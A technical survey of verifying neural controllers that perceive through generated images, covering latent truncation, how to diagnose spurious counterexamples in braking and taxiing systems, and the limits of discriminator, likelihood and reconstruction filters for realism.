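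An experiment could show how much perception error the smaller box excludes. For each of a few hundred distances, a researcher could draw 1,000 latent vectors as in training and another 1,000 from the box, generate the images, and run the controller's distance network on them. The comparison should include the distance estimates as well as the pixels, because the network may ignore a large change in the sky and react to a small one on the obstacle. If the estimates varied by 10 centimetres inside the box and by 3 metres over the full range, the proof would have excluded most of the perception error that the latents were meant to represent.

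The researcher could also rerun the simulations in the verified cells with latents drawn from the full range. Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations per cell to look for collisions. At that rate, the 6,536 verified cells would take about 33 million runs, and Akinwande and colleagues describe this kind of search as the part of their procedure that needs the least computation. A collision would show that the cell's verdict depends on the size of the box, although the image that caused it might still be an artifact.

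### Truncation in image generation

People who generate images for other purposes face the same tradeoff between realism and variety, and they manage it with truncation. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) describes training a generator on normally distributed latents, then redrawing any latent value whose magnitude exceeds a threshold when producing images. This improved individual images but reduced variety. The truncated latents all lie in a box like those used by verifiers. *Your Local GAN* (2019) reports that a threshold of two standard deviations was a good compromise, giving realistic images with enough diversity to reproduce an arbitrary real one.

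Another method shrinks the latents instead of redrawing them. The generator in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), known as StyleGAN, first converts the input z into an intermediate vector w and then makes the image from w. Truncation replaces w by

*w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),*

where w̄ is the average of w over many random inputs and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes. At ψ = 0.6, every vector keeps 60% of its distance from the average, and at ψ = 0 every input gives the same image, which for a generator of faces is a kind of average face. The paper's explanation for the better images is that rare kinds of picture are scarce in the training data, so the generator has trouble learning them.

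Redrawing affects only the outliers, while shrinking moves every vector, so the two give different samples. A proof, however, depends only on the set of allowed vectors. Applying the shrinking formula directly to the taxiing latents, with an average of 0 and ψ = 0.8, would map the range from −1 to 1 to the range from −0.8 to 0.8, which is the box that Katz and colleagues chose.

That kind of box may be an inefficient way to gain realism. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* compares several truncation methods on a StyleGAN trained on faces. Methods that restrict the input z, including cuts along each latent's axis, gave a clearly worse trade-off between realism and coverage than those that restrict the intermediate vector w. How often training drew a value of z was a poor predictor of its image's quality. A verifier could start from w instead, but that would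 require describing which values of w can occur. The small taxiing generator has no such intermediate vector.

### How truncation changes the failures

The effect of truncation on failures matters for counterexamples, and scores for random samples do not show it. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested this effect on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). For each set they used a StyleGAN-type generator and a separate image classifier. They generated an image that the classifier labelled correctly, then blended its latents with those of a rival class until the label changed. They rejected blends that differed too much from the starting image.

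The researchers aimed for 25 of these misclassified images for each value of ψ. Two people judged whether each image was still a valid example of its original class, without seeing the value of ψ or the classifier's prediction. The researchers then measured diversity as the average perceptual distance between pairs of images that passed.

| ψ | MNIST valid | MNIST diversity | Fashion-MNIST valid | Fashion-MNIST diversity | CIFAR-10 valid | CIFAR-10 diversity |
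|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 44% | 0.194 | 92% | 0.240 | 52% | 0.424 |
| 0.9 | 48% | 0.224 | 96% | 0.236 | 52% | 0.404 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.215 | 100% | 0.173 | 64% | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 56% | 0.190 | 100% | 0.203 | 60% | 0.406 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 96% | 0.166 | 68% | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 0.143 | 100% | 0.170 | 64% | 0.338 |

Truncating to ψ = 0.6 reduced the number of misclassified digit images that people rejected from 14 of 25 to 5, but diversity fell by 22%. Nearly all the clothing images were already valid, so truncating to 0.6 added only one valid image, while diversity fell by 31%. On the photographs, the number of valid images rose from 13 to 17 and diversity fell by 10%.

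The samples are small, so a single image changes the rate by four percentage points. The gain of four images on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance. The rise from 11 to 20 on the digits is harder to explain by chance, although ψ = 0.6 was the best of five truncated settings. Each diversity score is based on 11 to 25 images. The researchers stopped at ψ = 0.5 because stronger truncation might reduce the variety of images so much that the validity rate would be misleadingly high.

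Moderate truncation seems a worthwhile tradeoff when testing a classifier, because the tester can discard invalid images and add other tests later. It is less suitable for a proof, because a single invalid failure is enough to falsify a cell, and even at the best setting for digits, a fifth of the failures were invalid. Some of these images may have become invalid through the blending, which a latent box does not involve.

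Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ separately for each starting image, only as far as the image needed to pass their automatic checks. On the digits, this gave 15 valid failures from 161 starting images, compared with 20 from 455 at a fixed ψ of 0.6. It also gave the highest diversity of any setting, 0.252. On CIFAR-10, it was no better than leaving the images untruncated. The digits result suggests that truncating every image equally removes some images that were fine. For the taxiing system, a researcher could choose a different box for each group of cells and shrink it only where the artifacts appear.

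### Choosing the box after seeing the results

Katz and colleagues cut their box after analysing their first verification results, for good reasons. The range from −1 to 1 was a convention of the training procedure with no physical meaning, so there was no particular reason to verify exactly that range. Images near the edge had artifacts that the aircraft would never meet. They reported the change and checked recall. The proof over the smaller box is valid for that box, whatever the reason for choosing it.

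Shrinking the box can weaken the evidence that a successful proof provides. A researcher who keeps shrinking it will almost always get a proof eventually, provided that the controller is safe on the images at the centre and the bounds tighten as the box shrinks. In the limit, the box is a single point and the proof covers one image per state. Katz and colleagues report only one reduction, to a round number, which they justified by the look of the images. But a reader who sees only the final box cannot tell whether it was reduced once for a reason like theirs or repeatedly until the proof succeeded.

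Shrinking the latent box can also remove real hazards along with the artifacts. The two are likely to occur together because generators render rare conditions badly. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, generated faces with low realism scores often included hats, microphones or objects partly covering the face. Faces with high scores had less of this variety, although real photographs also contain hats and microphones. On a runway, the equivalent might be worn paint or fresh skid marks.

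Suppose the taxiing generator drew a worn centreline only when one latent was above 0.8, and always drew it with a smear. An engineer would remove the smears by capping that latent at 0.8, which would also remove every image of worn paint. If the controller steers badly over worn paint, verification would fail on the original box and succeed on the smaller one, but the real aircraft would be no safer.

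One answer is to choose the box using evidence that does not involve the controller. Bharadhwaj and colleagues did this by using a realism test on chest X-rays to choose which latent ranges to report. But a realism test can only favour smaller boxes, since a box containing only the most ordinary X-ray would pass easily, so the researcher also needs to measure what the box leaves out.

The researcher could do this with camera images set aside in advance. They would divide the images into two groups and, using the same search as in the recall test, find the latent that best reproduces each image in the first group. They would then choose a box that contains nearly all of these latents and record it before running the verifier. With the second group, they could measure how often no latent in the box reproduces a camera image to within a chosen tolerance.

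Akinwande and colleagues set aside 1,002 of the taxiing images for testing their own image models. If a box reproduced all 1,002, a researcher could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 0.3% of images from the same source. This holds only if nobody used those images to choose the box or train the generator. It also covers only the conditions under which the images were taken, and Katz and colleagues took all of theirs on one 200-metre stretch of runway.

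A researcher who expects artifacts at the edge can train on latents from −1 to 1 and decide beforehand to verify only ±0.8. Training may still have assigned some real variation to the outer strip, which the held-out images would help reveal. If artifacts turn up inside the planned box, the researcher can retrain the generator or shrink the box again, then repeat the count on new images. Publishing both the failed and successful proofs, along with the counterexamples that the cut removed, would let other people check those images for real variation such as worn paint.

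## How can one tell whether a counterexample is a real hazard?

Akinwande and colleagues repeat each crash in higher-precision arithmetic before they count it as a counterexample, which guards against rounding errors. But this only confirms that the controller fails on the generator's images. It doesn't show whether the car would crash on a road or, if it would, which part an engineer should repair.

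### Why the simulated car crashed

A counterexample can have at least five causes, and they call for different repairs.

| Cause | Example with the braking car | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible image | The obstacle is a grey smear that no camera would record, and the network takes it for something far away | The generator or the latent box |
| Mismatched state | The generator receives a distance of 30 metres but draws the obstacle at 45, and the car brakes correctly for 45 | The generator |
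| Impossible sequence | The sun jumps from the horizon to overhead between two frames | The rule for how latents may change |
| Perception failure | A camera could have taken the image at 30 metres, and the network estimates 45 | The perception network |
| Hopeless state | The car starts 20 metres from the obstacle at 30 metres per second | The set of starting states |

A counterexample is spurious if it depends on an implausible image, an image that doesn't match the car's state, or an impossible sequence, because the deployed car would never encounter these. A crash from a state where a crash is already unavoidable would happen on a real road too, but the camera would not be the cause.

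A crash can also have several causes within one run. At 20 metres per second, a smear that delays braking by half a second uses up 10 metres, and a real misjudgement later in the run may use up another 10. If the car had 15 metres to spare, it crashes only because both happened.

An inconclusive result differs from a counterexample because it identifies no failure. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, distinguished the two when they checked a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. They divided a range of distances and yaw angles (the car's direction relative to the line) into 400 cells and asked whether the estimate always stayed within 25 centimetres of the true distance. Their solver proved this for 218 cells, found a counterexample in 56 and reached no answer in 126. Counting the unanswered cells as failures would have raised the failure rate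 from 14% to more than 45%.

In the braking system, only one of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues left undecided turned out to contain a counterexample. Treating every undecided cell as a counterexample would have been a very large mistake.

### Crashes that no controller could prevent

Most of the counterexamples in the braking system come from hopeless states, which a short calculation can identify. Full braking adds 5.40 metres per second squared to the 2.53 at which the car slows by itself, for a total of 7.93. A car that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/(2*a*) metres. With *a* = 7.93, a crash is unavoidable when the distance *d* to the obstacle satisfies

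*d < v² / 15.86.*

At 20 metres per second the limit is 25.2 metres. Integrating the limit over speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second gives the area of the region from which the car is certain to crash, 30³ / (3 × 15.86) = 567.5. That is 31.5% of the whole grid, which has an area of 60 × 30 = 1,800.

By the same formula with *a* = 2.53, the car stops in time even if it never brakes when *d* > *v*²/5.06, which holds for about 39% of the grid. The camera can therefore affect the outcome only in the remaining 30%. At 10 metres per second, these are starting distances between 6.3 and 19.8 metres.

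There are 3,464 falsified cells in the grey version and 3,498 in the colour one, more than 31.5% of the grid in each case. The share is this high partly because a single failing state falsifies a whole cell. By the formula, 3,251 cells contain at least one hopeless state. The simulated car also travels at its old speed for 0.05 seconds before each speed reduction takes effect, which raises the count to about 3,300.

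No verifier can prove a cell safe if it contains a hopeless state. Every cell of the grey version now has a verdict, so all the cells with hopeless states must be among the 3,464 falsified ones. They make up about 95% of the falsified cells, leaving roughly 150 whose failures need another explanation. The colour version leaves a little under 200, and its undecided cells may add more.

The two versions use different images, generators and perception networks, yet their falsified counts differ by only 34, as one would expect if most of the failures were physically unavoidable. Akinwande and colleagues do not report what caused the other failures. Some may be unrelated to the images, because a car that starts just outside the region where no braking can prevent a crash must brake fully at once. A controller that brakes a moment late will crash even if it has the exact distance.

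### How many failures depend on implausible images

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, compared a network's failures with and without a generator in front of it. The network, DroNet, takes a 200 × 200 pixel black-and-white image and outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision for a small drone. Each of their 10 properties requires the drone to steer close to straight ahead when the collision probability lies in a certain range. They searched for a violation of each property five times, first over all pixel values and then over the latents of a generator.

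All 50 searches over raw pixels found a violation, and the images looked like random noise. Searches that used a VAE's decoder as the generator found 28 violations, covering 6 of the 10 properties, and those that used a GAN found 9, covering 2. The researchers also measured how well a separate VAE, trained on the same photographs, could reconstruct each counterexample, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Images from the raw-pixel searches scored at most 0.11, while those from the generators scored at least 0.42.

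A generator removes many implausible images. Toledo and colleagues argue that a violation is probably invalid if it appears without a generator and disappears with one. But it could also disappear because the generator cannot produce the images that trigger the failure. At least four properties failed with the VAE but not with the GAN. Either the VAE's blurry images caused those failures or the GAN search missed real ones, and the counts are not enough to tell which. Toledo and colleagues noted that the GAN's images had sharper lines but fewer recognisable road features.

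The reconstruction score also has limits, because an image that is easier to reconstruct is not necessarily more realistic. In a second test, on a clothing classifier, counterexamples from the generator tended to score higher than real test photographs.

Fijalkow and Gupta saw a similar dependence on the generator when they tested digit classifiers. Their smallest classifier misread 1.1% of the digits from one GAN and 7.2% of those from another, which they had trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits as well as the originals. Whether the additional errors are hazards depends on whether people will write such digits where the classifier is used.

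### When the controller is right and the label is wrong

Searching for failures tends to produce mismatched states, in which the image does not match its label. A search looks for an image on which the network's answer differs from the label. It can succeed by finding an image that confuses the network, or by changing what the image shows while the label stays the same.

Riccio and Tonella measured how often altering an image to fool a classifier also changes the correct answer. They ran five tools that start from an image with a known label and alter it until the classifier changes its answer, assuming that the correct answer stays the same. Two people then judged what each altered image showed. For photographs of house numbers, on average only 38% of the valid images still showed the original digit.

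Sinvad, which changes one latent of a generator at a time, had the worst result there among latent-space tools. Starting from images of a 5, it produced 100 supposed misclassifications. The judges agreed that 67 of them showed a digit, but only 9% of those, or about six images, still showed a 5. The others looked like valid house numbers with a different digit, so the classifier was right not to label them 5.

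Label loss depended heavily on the kind of image. Two latent-space tools kept the label in 54% and 58% of valid handwritten digits, while a tool that slightly changes pixels kept it in 99%. For photographs of pizza, the latent-space tools kept the label in 83% and 100%. A few strokes can turn one digit into another, while a pizza has to change much more to become something else. Distances are probably more like digits, since drawing the obstacle slightly larger makes the image show a nearer obstacle.

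Giving the generator the state as an input should help keep the label correct, but training does not guarantee it. In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added one latent for the width of a gap in the lane marking. They wanted the latent to change the gap while the view of the line stayed fixed, and found that this worked only if they limited the size of the encoder. With a larger encoder, the latent could also carry information about the car's position, so a search over it could move the line and report a correct estimate as an error.

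Mismatched labels also do harm if an engineer trains on the counterexamples. Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, searched a VAE's latent space for images that worsen a robot's control, then retrained the robot's vision on them. This improved control by up to 36.2% over standard ways of varying training images, in conditions unlike the original training data. They keep the old label when only the weather or background changes. If the new scene calls for a different path, they suggest getting a new label from a separate planner.

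If an engineer doesn't check that a counterexample's label matches its image, they might train the braking car's network on an image labelled 30 metres that shows an obstacle at 45. Retraining would teach the network to underestimate distances, even though its original estimate was correct.

### Checking a counterexample

An engineer can narrow down the cause with a series of checks, starting with the cheapest.

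The engineer should exclude hopeless states, in which a crash is unavoidable even with perfect perception. For the braking car, these are the states where *d* is less than *v*²/15.86. This threshold depends on the assumed braking performance, and the hopeless region would be larger on a wet road. In a cell on the region's boundary, a counterexample from the hopeless part can hide a perception failure elsewhere in the cell, so the engineer should search the rest of the cell again with the hopeless states excluded.

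One test is to rerun the counterexample from the same starting state, giving the controller the true distance instead of the network's estimate. If the car still crashes, the braking decisions are at fault and better perception would not prevent the crash. If it stops in time, the distance estimates caused the original crash, but the test does not show whether the network misjudged the distance in a realistic image or the generator produced an unrealistic one.

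The engineer can take the latents of each frame in turn, keep them fixed for a whole run and see whether the car still crashes. A crash with fixed latents cannot be due to an impossible sequence of latents. A new search over fixed latents also takes fairly little compute, because it involves only the four latents and the two numbers that describe the starting state.

If no crash turns up with the latents held constant, the scene has to change for the car to fail, and the engineer must judge whether a real scene could change as fast as the counterexample requires. Constant latents don't suit the taxiing aircraft, because its view of the dashes should change as it moves. The engineer could instead record a simulated taxi run, find the latents that best reproduce each frame, and test with that sequence.

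One can test a counterexample by rendering the same state in the simulator. Serrano and colleagues designed their counterexamples with this kind of use in mind. Each one includes a distance and a yaw angle, so a program can act on it without anyone looking at the generated image. Their training images came from the driving simulator AirSim, so one could place the simulated car at the same distance and angle and take a new picture. They do not report doing this for their 56 counterexamples, but they do report that failures clustered near the marker at negative yaw angles and about 3 metres away at positive ones, which gives an engineer a good idea of where to take new pictures.

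If the network makes the same error on the simulator's image, the generator did not cause it. If it doesn't, the generator may have introduced an artifact, or the simulated scene may lack the condition that caused the failure. This check is easier when the latent has a physical meaning, like the sun's height in Akinwande and colleagues' work, because the simulator can reproduce it. The GAN's four latents correspond to no known condition, so the engineer would have to render each frame under many conditions. Rendering 19 sun heights for each frame of a 238-frame run would take about 4,500 images, which is easily manageable, but these would vary only the sun. The simulator's images can also differ from photographs.

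An engineer can compare the generated image with the most similar camera images whose states are known. Suppose the generator received a crosstrack position of 2 metres, but the most similar camera images all come from about 5 metres. This suggests that the generated image doesn't match its state. If the most similar images do come from 2 metres, the engineer can run the network on them, and a similar error would confirm a real perception failure.

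A correct answer on the camera image nearest to a counterexample is only weak evidence that the counterexample is not a real hazard. The image collection may contain no photograph of the dangerous condition. Pixel similarity can also mislead, because the two images may differ only in a small patch that the network relies on, and that patch could be an artifact or a real skid mark.

One check is to estimate the state with an independent model. Suppose the generator received 30 metres and the controller's network estimates 45. If a second network also estimates 45, the 30-metre label is probably wrong. If it estimates 30, the image probably shows the right state and the controller's network is wrong, although an artifact that affects only one of the networks would give the same result. A third answer, such as 12 metres, suggests that the image is hard to interpret.

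The second network has to be accurate enough to detect the mismatch. Akinwande and colleagues trained several distance networks on simulated road images. On new images, the convolutional network in their main colour result was off by 0.38 metres on average, and a much larger attention network by 0.17 metres. Networks like these could detect a mismatch of several metres but not one of 20 centimetres. Because they were trained on the same images, they may also make the same mistakes. A network with different training data, or a geometric calculation from the edges of the road, would be better evidence. People can also help, but in Riccio and Tonella's study, the two judges disagreed on about a quarter of the house numbers from Sinvad.

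An engineer can first test a suspected perception failure on the real car by parking it at the distance in question, taking photographs in different light and weather, and running the network on them. Driving the car at a soft target then shows whether the error is large enough to cause a crash. One crash confirms the hazard, but runs without a crash are weak evidence against it. After 20 such runs, the true crash rate under those conditions could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, and the runs may not have included the counterexample's conditions, such as a low sun.

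### Do failures in a generated world happen on real machines?

The final check would matter less if failures found with generated images usually recurred on hardware. Akinwande and colleagues write that this has been shown, but the paper they cite, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026), instead tests an alarm for failures on a real robot. Ward and colleagues trained a world model, a network that predicts what a robot's cameras will record next, on 83 recordings of a two-armed robot successfully handling data-centre cables. The model also outputs how uncertain its prediction is, and they used high uncertainty as the alarm while a technician steered the real robot remotely.

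The alarm classified 92% of 16 test recordings correctly, 9 of which contained a failure such as a dropped cable. This is evidence that a world model can recognise real failures as they happen. Ward and colleagues did not search for failures inside the model and then try to reproduce them on the robot. A person, not a learned controller, steered the robot. Uncertainty also rose during some abandoned attempts to grab a cable, which the researchers did not count as failures.

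*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches inside world models that generate video from random noise. It adjusts the noise until the video shows a chosen event, such as a collision or a spill, and keeps the video believable by penalising noise that looks unlike the noise used in training. This search detected 94% of dangerous outcomes, compared with 54% for ordinary sampling. Choosing actions that avoid those outcomes raised a robot controller's success rate from 39% to 71%.

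These gains suggest that the failures are informative on the whole. But Seo and colleagues call an outcome plausible if the learned model supports it, so a mistake that the model makes routinely would also count as plausible. In a test on a simple simulated car, they could check whether a predicted failure was possible because they knew the car's rules of motion exactly. An engineer working with a road scene doesn't have exact rules to check against.

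Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *WorldFailBench*. They ran the same robot controllers in seven video world models and in a reference environment, from matching starting conditions. For most of the results, the reference was RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots. They sorted failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. The rates of each kind of failure in the world models differed from those in the reference by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. Two runs of the reference simulator differed by only 6.1 points.

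The models also predicted failures at the wrong point in a task. In one block-sorting task, 66% of the reference runs failed when the robot tried to grasp the smallest block. In one world model, only 6% of runs failed at that point, and 46% failed later, when the robot was placing a block. An engineer relying on that model would have worked on placing instead of grasping.

Zhang and colleagues looked at small scene changes that sharply altered a controller's success rate. In 95.2% of 420 comparisons, the world model understated the change. For example, when they rotated a bottle by 20 degrees, one controller's success rate fell from 100% to 0% in the reference simulator. Two world models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement.

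These video models are far larger than the generators that verifiers can handle, and they predict whole scenes over time, so the error rates do not apply to the taxiing or braking systems. But the comparison shows that a generated world can be moderately accurate about which controllers succeed more often and still inaccurate about which failures occur and where.

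## Can a discriminator or a likelihood score filter out unrealistic images?

Checking every counterexample by hand takes time, so an automatic realism filter could sort them first. The filter scores each image and discards those that score below a threshold τ.

An engineer can also build the filter into the property. If R(x) is the realism score of image x, the one-step property becomes

*for all s in S and all z in Z, if R(G(s, z)) ≥ τ, then f(s, C(G(s, z))) is safe.*

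The framework of Toledo and colleagues allows a condition like this on the generated image, but in the version they tested, the condition was always true.

Discarding a counterexample as an artifact does not verify the cell, because the cell may contain others. If the filter is part of the condition being verified, the verifier can prove the cell safe for every image that passes. But the search then looks for images that pass the filter and make the controller fail, so it tends to find unrealistic images that the filter wrongly accepts. The verifier also has to compute bounds on the score. If those bounds lie on both sides of τ for some piece of the latent box, it cannot exclude the images in that piece, however unrealistic they look.

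### What a discriminator's score measures

A GAN comes with a possible filter, its discriminator. Let p_r(x) be the probability density of camera images and p_g(x) that of generated images. Discriminator training tries to maximise

*∫ [p_r(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx.*

The value of D at one image affects only the integrand at that image, so one can maximise it separately for each x. Setting the derivative p_r/D − p_g/(1 − D) to zero gives the best possible discriminator,

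*D\*(x) = p_r(x) / (p_r(x) + p_g(x)).*

The score therefore depends on how often the camera takes an image relative to how often the generator draws it. In *Deep Verifier Networks*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2019) use this relation to estimate an unknown density. They train a discriminator to distinguish samples of the unknown distribution from samples of a known one, then calculate the unknown density from the discriminator's output.

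For a perfect generator, p_g equals p_r and the optimal discriminator D\* outputs 1/2 everywhere. Images from a very good generator all score close to 1/2, and the small differences between their scores may mostly reflect noise in training.

A low score can also mean that the generator produces a realistic image more often than the camera does. Suppose half of all camera images show a runway dash and the generator never draws one. Its images are perfectly realistic, but it produces them twice as often as the camera does, so D\* is 1/3 and a threshold of 1/2 would reject every one. This could happen in practice, since Katz and colleagues saw a network that seemed to draw only the stretches between dashes.

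The formula gives an even less useful answer if the real and generated images do not overlap. In the taxiing system they almost never do, because the generated images form a thin sheet and camera images rarely fall exactly on it. The best possible discriminator would then score every generated image 0, so none would pass the filter. Trained discriminators are smoother and are trained on a limited number of images, so they give scores between 0 and 1 that depend partly on the network's size and how long it trained.

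Where neither distribution has any density, the formula gives 0/0, but the discriminator still outputs a number. Che and colleagues cite a digit classifier that was 91% confident about random noise, and a discriminator can be just as wrong about images unlike any it trained on. A verifier can reach such images through the corners of a large latent box. In the taxiing system, the proof uses a small network that imitates the generator the discriminator trained against, so some of the small network's images may also be unlike any the discriminator trained on.

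The generator was trained against the same discriminator that would now filter its images. The discriminator would reject any obvious fakes that survived training. But training did nothing to remove artifacts that the discriminator scored as realistic, so the filter would accept them too. An engineer could train a new discriminator on the counterexamples the verifier has found, but the next search would then look for images that the new discriminator wrongly accepts.

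A discriminator that receives the state along with the image can give a low score to a realistic picture of an obstacle at the wrong distance. A filter that receives only the image would accept that picture.

### Likelihood and simple images

GANs do not give the probability density of an image, so a likelihood filter needs another model. A common choice is a normalizing flow, an invertible network f that turns an image x into a latent vector of the same size, usually with a standard normal distribution. Its density follows from the change-of-variables formula,

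*p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |det ∂f/∂x|.*

The determinant measures how much f stretches volume near x. Where f stretches more, a small region around the image maps to a larger region of the latent space and so receives more probability.

A flow can give a higher density to images unlike its training set than to new images of the kind it was trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46, and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a density about 10⁹⁹⁰ times higher for the house numbers.

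VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time, also gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images when trained on CIFAR-10. For Glow, the determinant accounted for most of this difference, but flows with the same determinant for every image had the same problem. A flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher density.

A likelihood score can accept an unrealistic image even when the model is perfect. Suppose the 128 pixels of a taxiing image vary independently around mid-grey, each with a normal distribution. The image with the highest density is a plain grey rectangle, which a camera would practically never take. In a typical image, the squared deviations, measured in standard deviations, add up to about 128, so its log-density is about 64 lower than the grey rectangle's. The grey rectangle is therefore about 6 × 10²⁷ times as dense, and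 any density threshold that accepts typical images also accepts it.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal with a formula from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. If P is the distribution of the training images, Q that of the foreign images and M the model, then

*E_P[log M] − E_Q[log M] = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).*

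The average log-density that a model p gives its training images, minus the average it gives foreign images, is KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P), where P is the distribution of training images and Q is the distribution of foreign images. KL measures how badly the model fits a distribution, and H is the entropy, which is higher for more varied images. If the foreign images are simple enough, H(Q) − H(P) is so negative that the whole sum falls below zero, and the foreign images score higher on average even if the model fits P perfectly. An artifact that wipes out detail in a generated runway scene could therefore raise the likelihood score.

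Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection, that density depends on how the data are represented. For example, suppose a pixel's brightness b lies between 0 and 1 with density 2b. A bright pixel at 0.9 has density 1.8 and a dark one at 0.3 has density 0.6. If the file stores b² instead, both pixels have density 1. If it stores b⁴, the bright pixel has density 0.6 and the dark one 5.6. The pixels and their probabilities are the same in each case, but a filter that rejects densities below 1 would reject the dark pixel when the file stores b and the bright one when it stores b⁴.

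Fixing one format, such as ordinary pixel values, does not solve the problem, because nothing about that format makes its densities a better guide to what a camera can see. Whether a filter accepts an image should not depend on the choice of format. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that anomaly detection needs explicit assumptions about what counts as an anomaly.

The discriminator's ratio avoids this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies p_r and p_g by the same factor, which cancels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that the chance that x is foreign depends on the ratio of its density among foreign images to its density among familiar ones, which the density among familiar images alone does not determine. But the ratio requires a model of the foreign images. The discriminator uses the generator's output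 as that model, so it learns nothing about other kinds of foreign images.

### Attempts to repair the likelihood score

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) proposes accepting an image only if its log-density is close to the average for the training distribution. This typicality test would reject the plain grey rectangle, whose density is far too high. But the test still depends on the choice of coordinates, and Le Lan and Dinh show that it accepts every image in coordinates where the density is uniform.

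Other researchers subtract a second score from the log-density. A likelihood ratio subtracts the log-density under another model, for instance one that captures general features of backgrounds. Complexity methods correct for how simple the image is, using measures such as its compressed file size.

Kim and Yoon compared these methods using one type of flow and ten pairs of image collections, five of which are shown here. Each number in the table is the probability that a random familiar image scores better than a random foreign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

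| Trained on / foreign images | Likelihood | Complexity | Typicality | Likelihood ratio | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 / faces | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Clothing / digits | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Faces / CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Digits / clothing | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

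All three corrections help greatly on the first pair, but each does worse than guessing on at least one other pair. An engineer would need to know beforehand what the artifacts look like to choose among them.

The last column does not use the flow. It measures an image's similarity to its nearest training image, using a network pretrained on a large photograph collection. Kim and Yoon's method adds noise to an image, with more noise for images that resemble the training set less, and then measures the likelihood. It worked about equally well when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image. The flow's score depended on the amount of noise, and all the information about the image came from the similarity measure.

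In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) defend likelihood, but compute it on the features that a pretrained encoder extracts from images instead of on pixels. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Diffusion models trained on encoder features usually gave out-of-distribution images lower likelihoods. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, 32% of the out-of-distribution images still passed with their best self-supervised encoder, and 80% passed with their worst.

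Features may help to sort counterexamples, but to use them in a proof, the verifier would have to bound the encoder as well as the generator and the controller. An encoder trained to recognise objects may also ignore a small smear that changes a distance estimate.

Li and colleagues found that flows with better likelihoods on faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images, and that a modern diffusion model could fail badly. They also consider the choice between definitions of typicality arbitrary. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports better detection from partly trained flows, using a score computed layer by layer. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) proposes another replacement for the single likelihood score, but it is designed for batches of images, whereas a counterexample has to be judged individually.

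### Reconstruction error and human judges

Software testers more often use reconstruction error. A VAE trained on real images should reproduce similar images well and strange ones badly, so a large error suggests an unrealistic image.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) built a filter of this kind, later known as DAIV, in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. It scores an image by the probability that the VAE's decoder gives to that image. To set the threshold, they score the training dataset and an unrelated dataset that they treat as invalid, then choose the threshold with the highest F-measure, which is high only if the filter accepts most valid images and few invalid ones.

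SelfOracle, a tool designed for self-driving systems, needs no invalid images to set its threshold. It fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors on training images. The engineer chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 1%, and the threshold is set so that 1% of the fitted distribution lies above it.

DAIV's threshold depends heavily on the collection of invalid images. If an engineer used photographs of faces for the taxiing system, the threshold would separate runways from faces, which is far easier than separating a real dash from a half-faded one.

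In their study of testing tools, Riccio and Tonella also compared both filters with 220 human judges recruited online. They left out images whose two judges disagreed about validity. The filters accepted 84% of the images and agreed with the judges 78% of the time.

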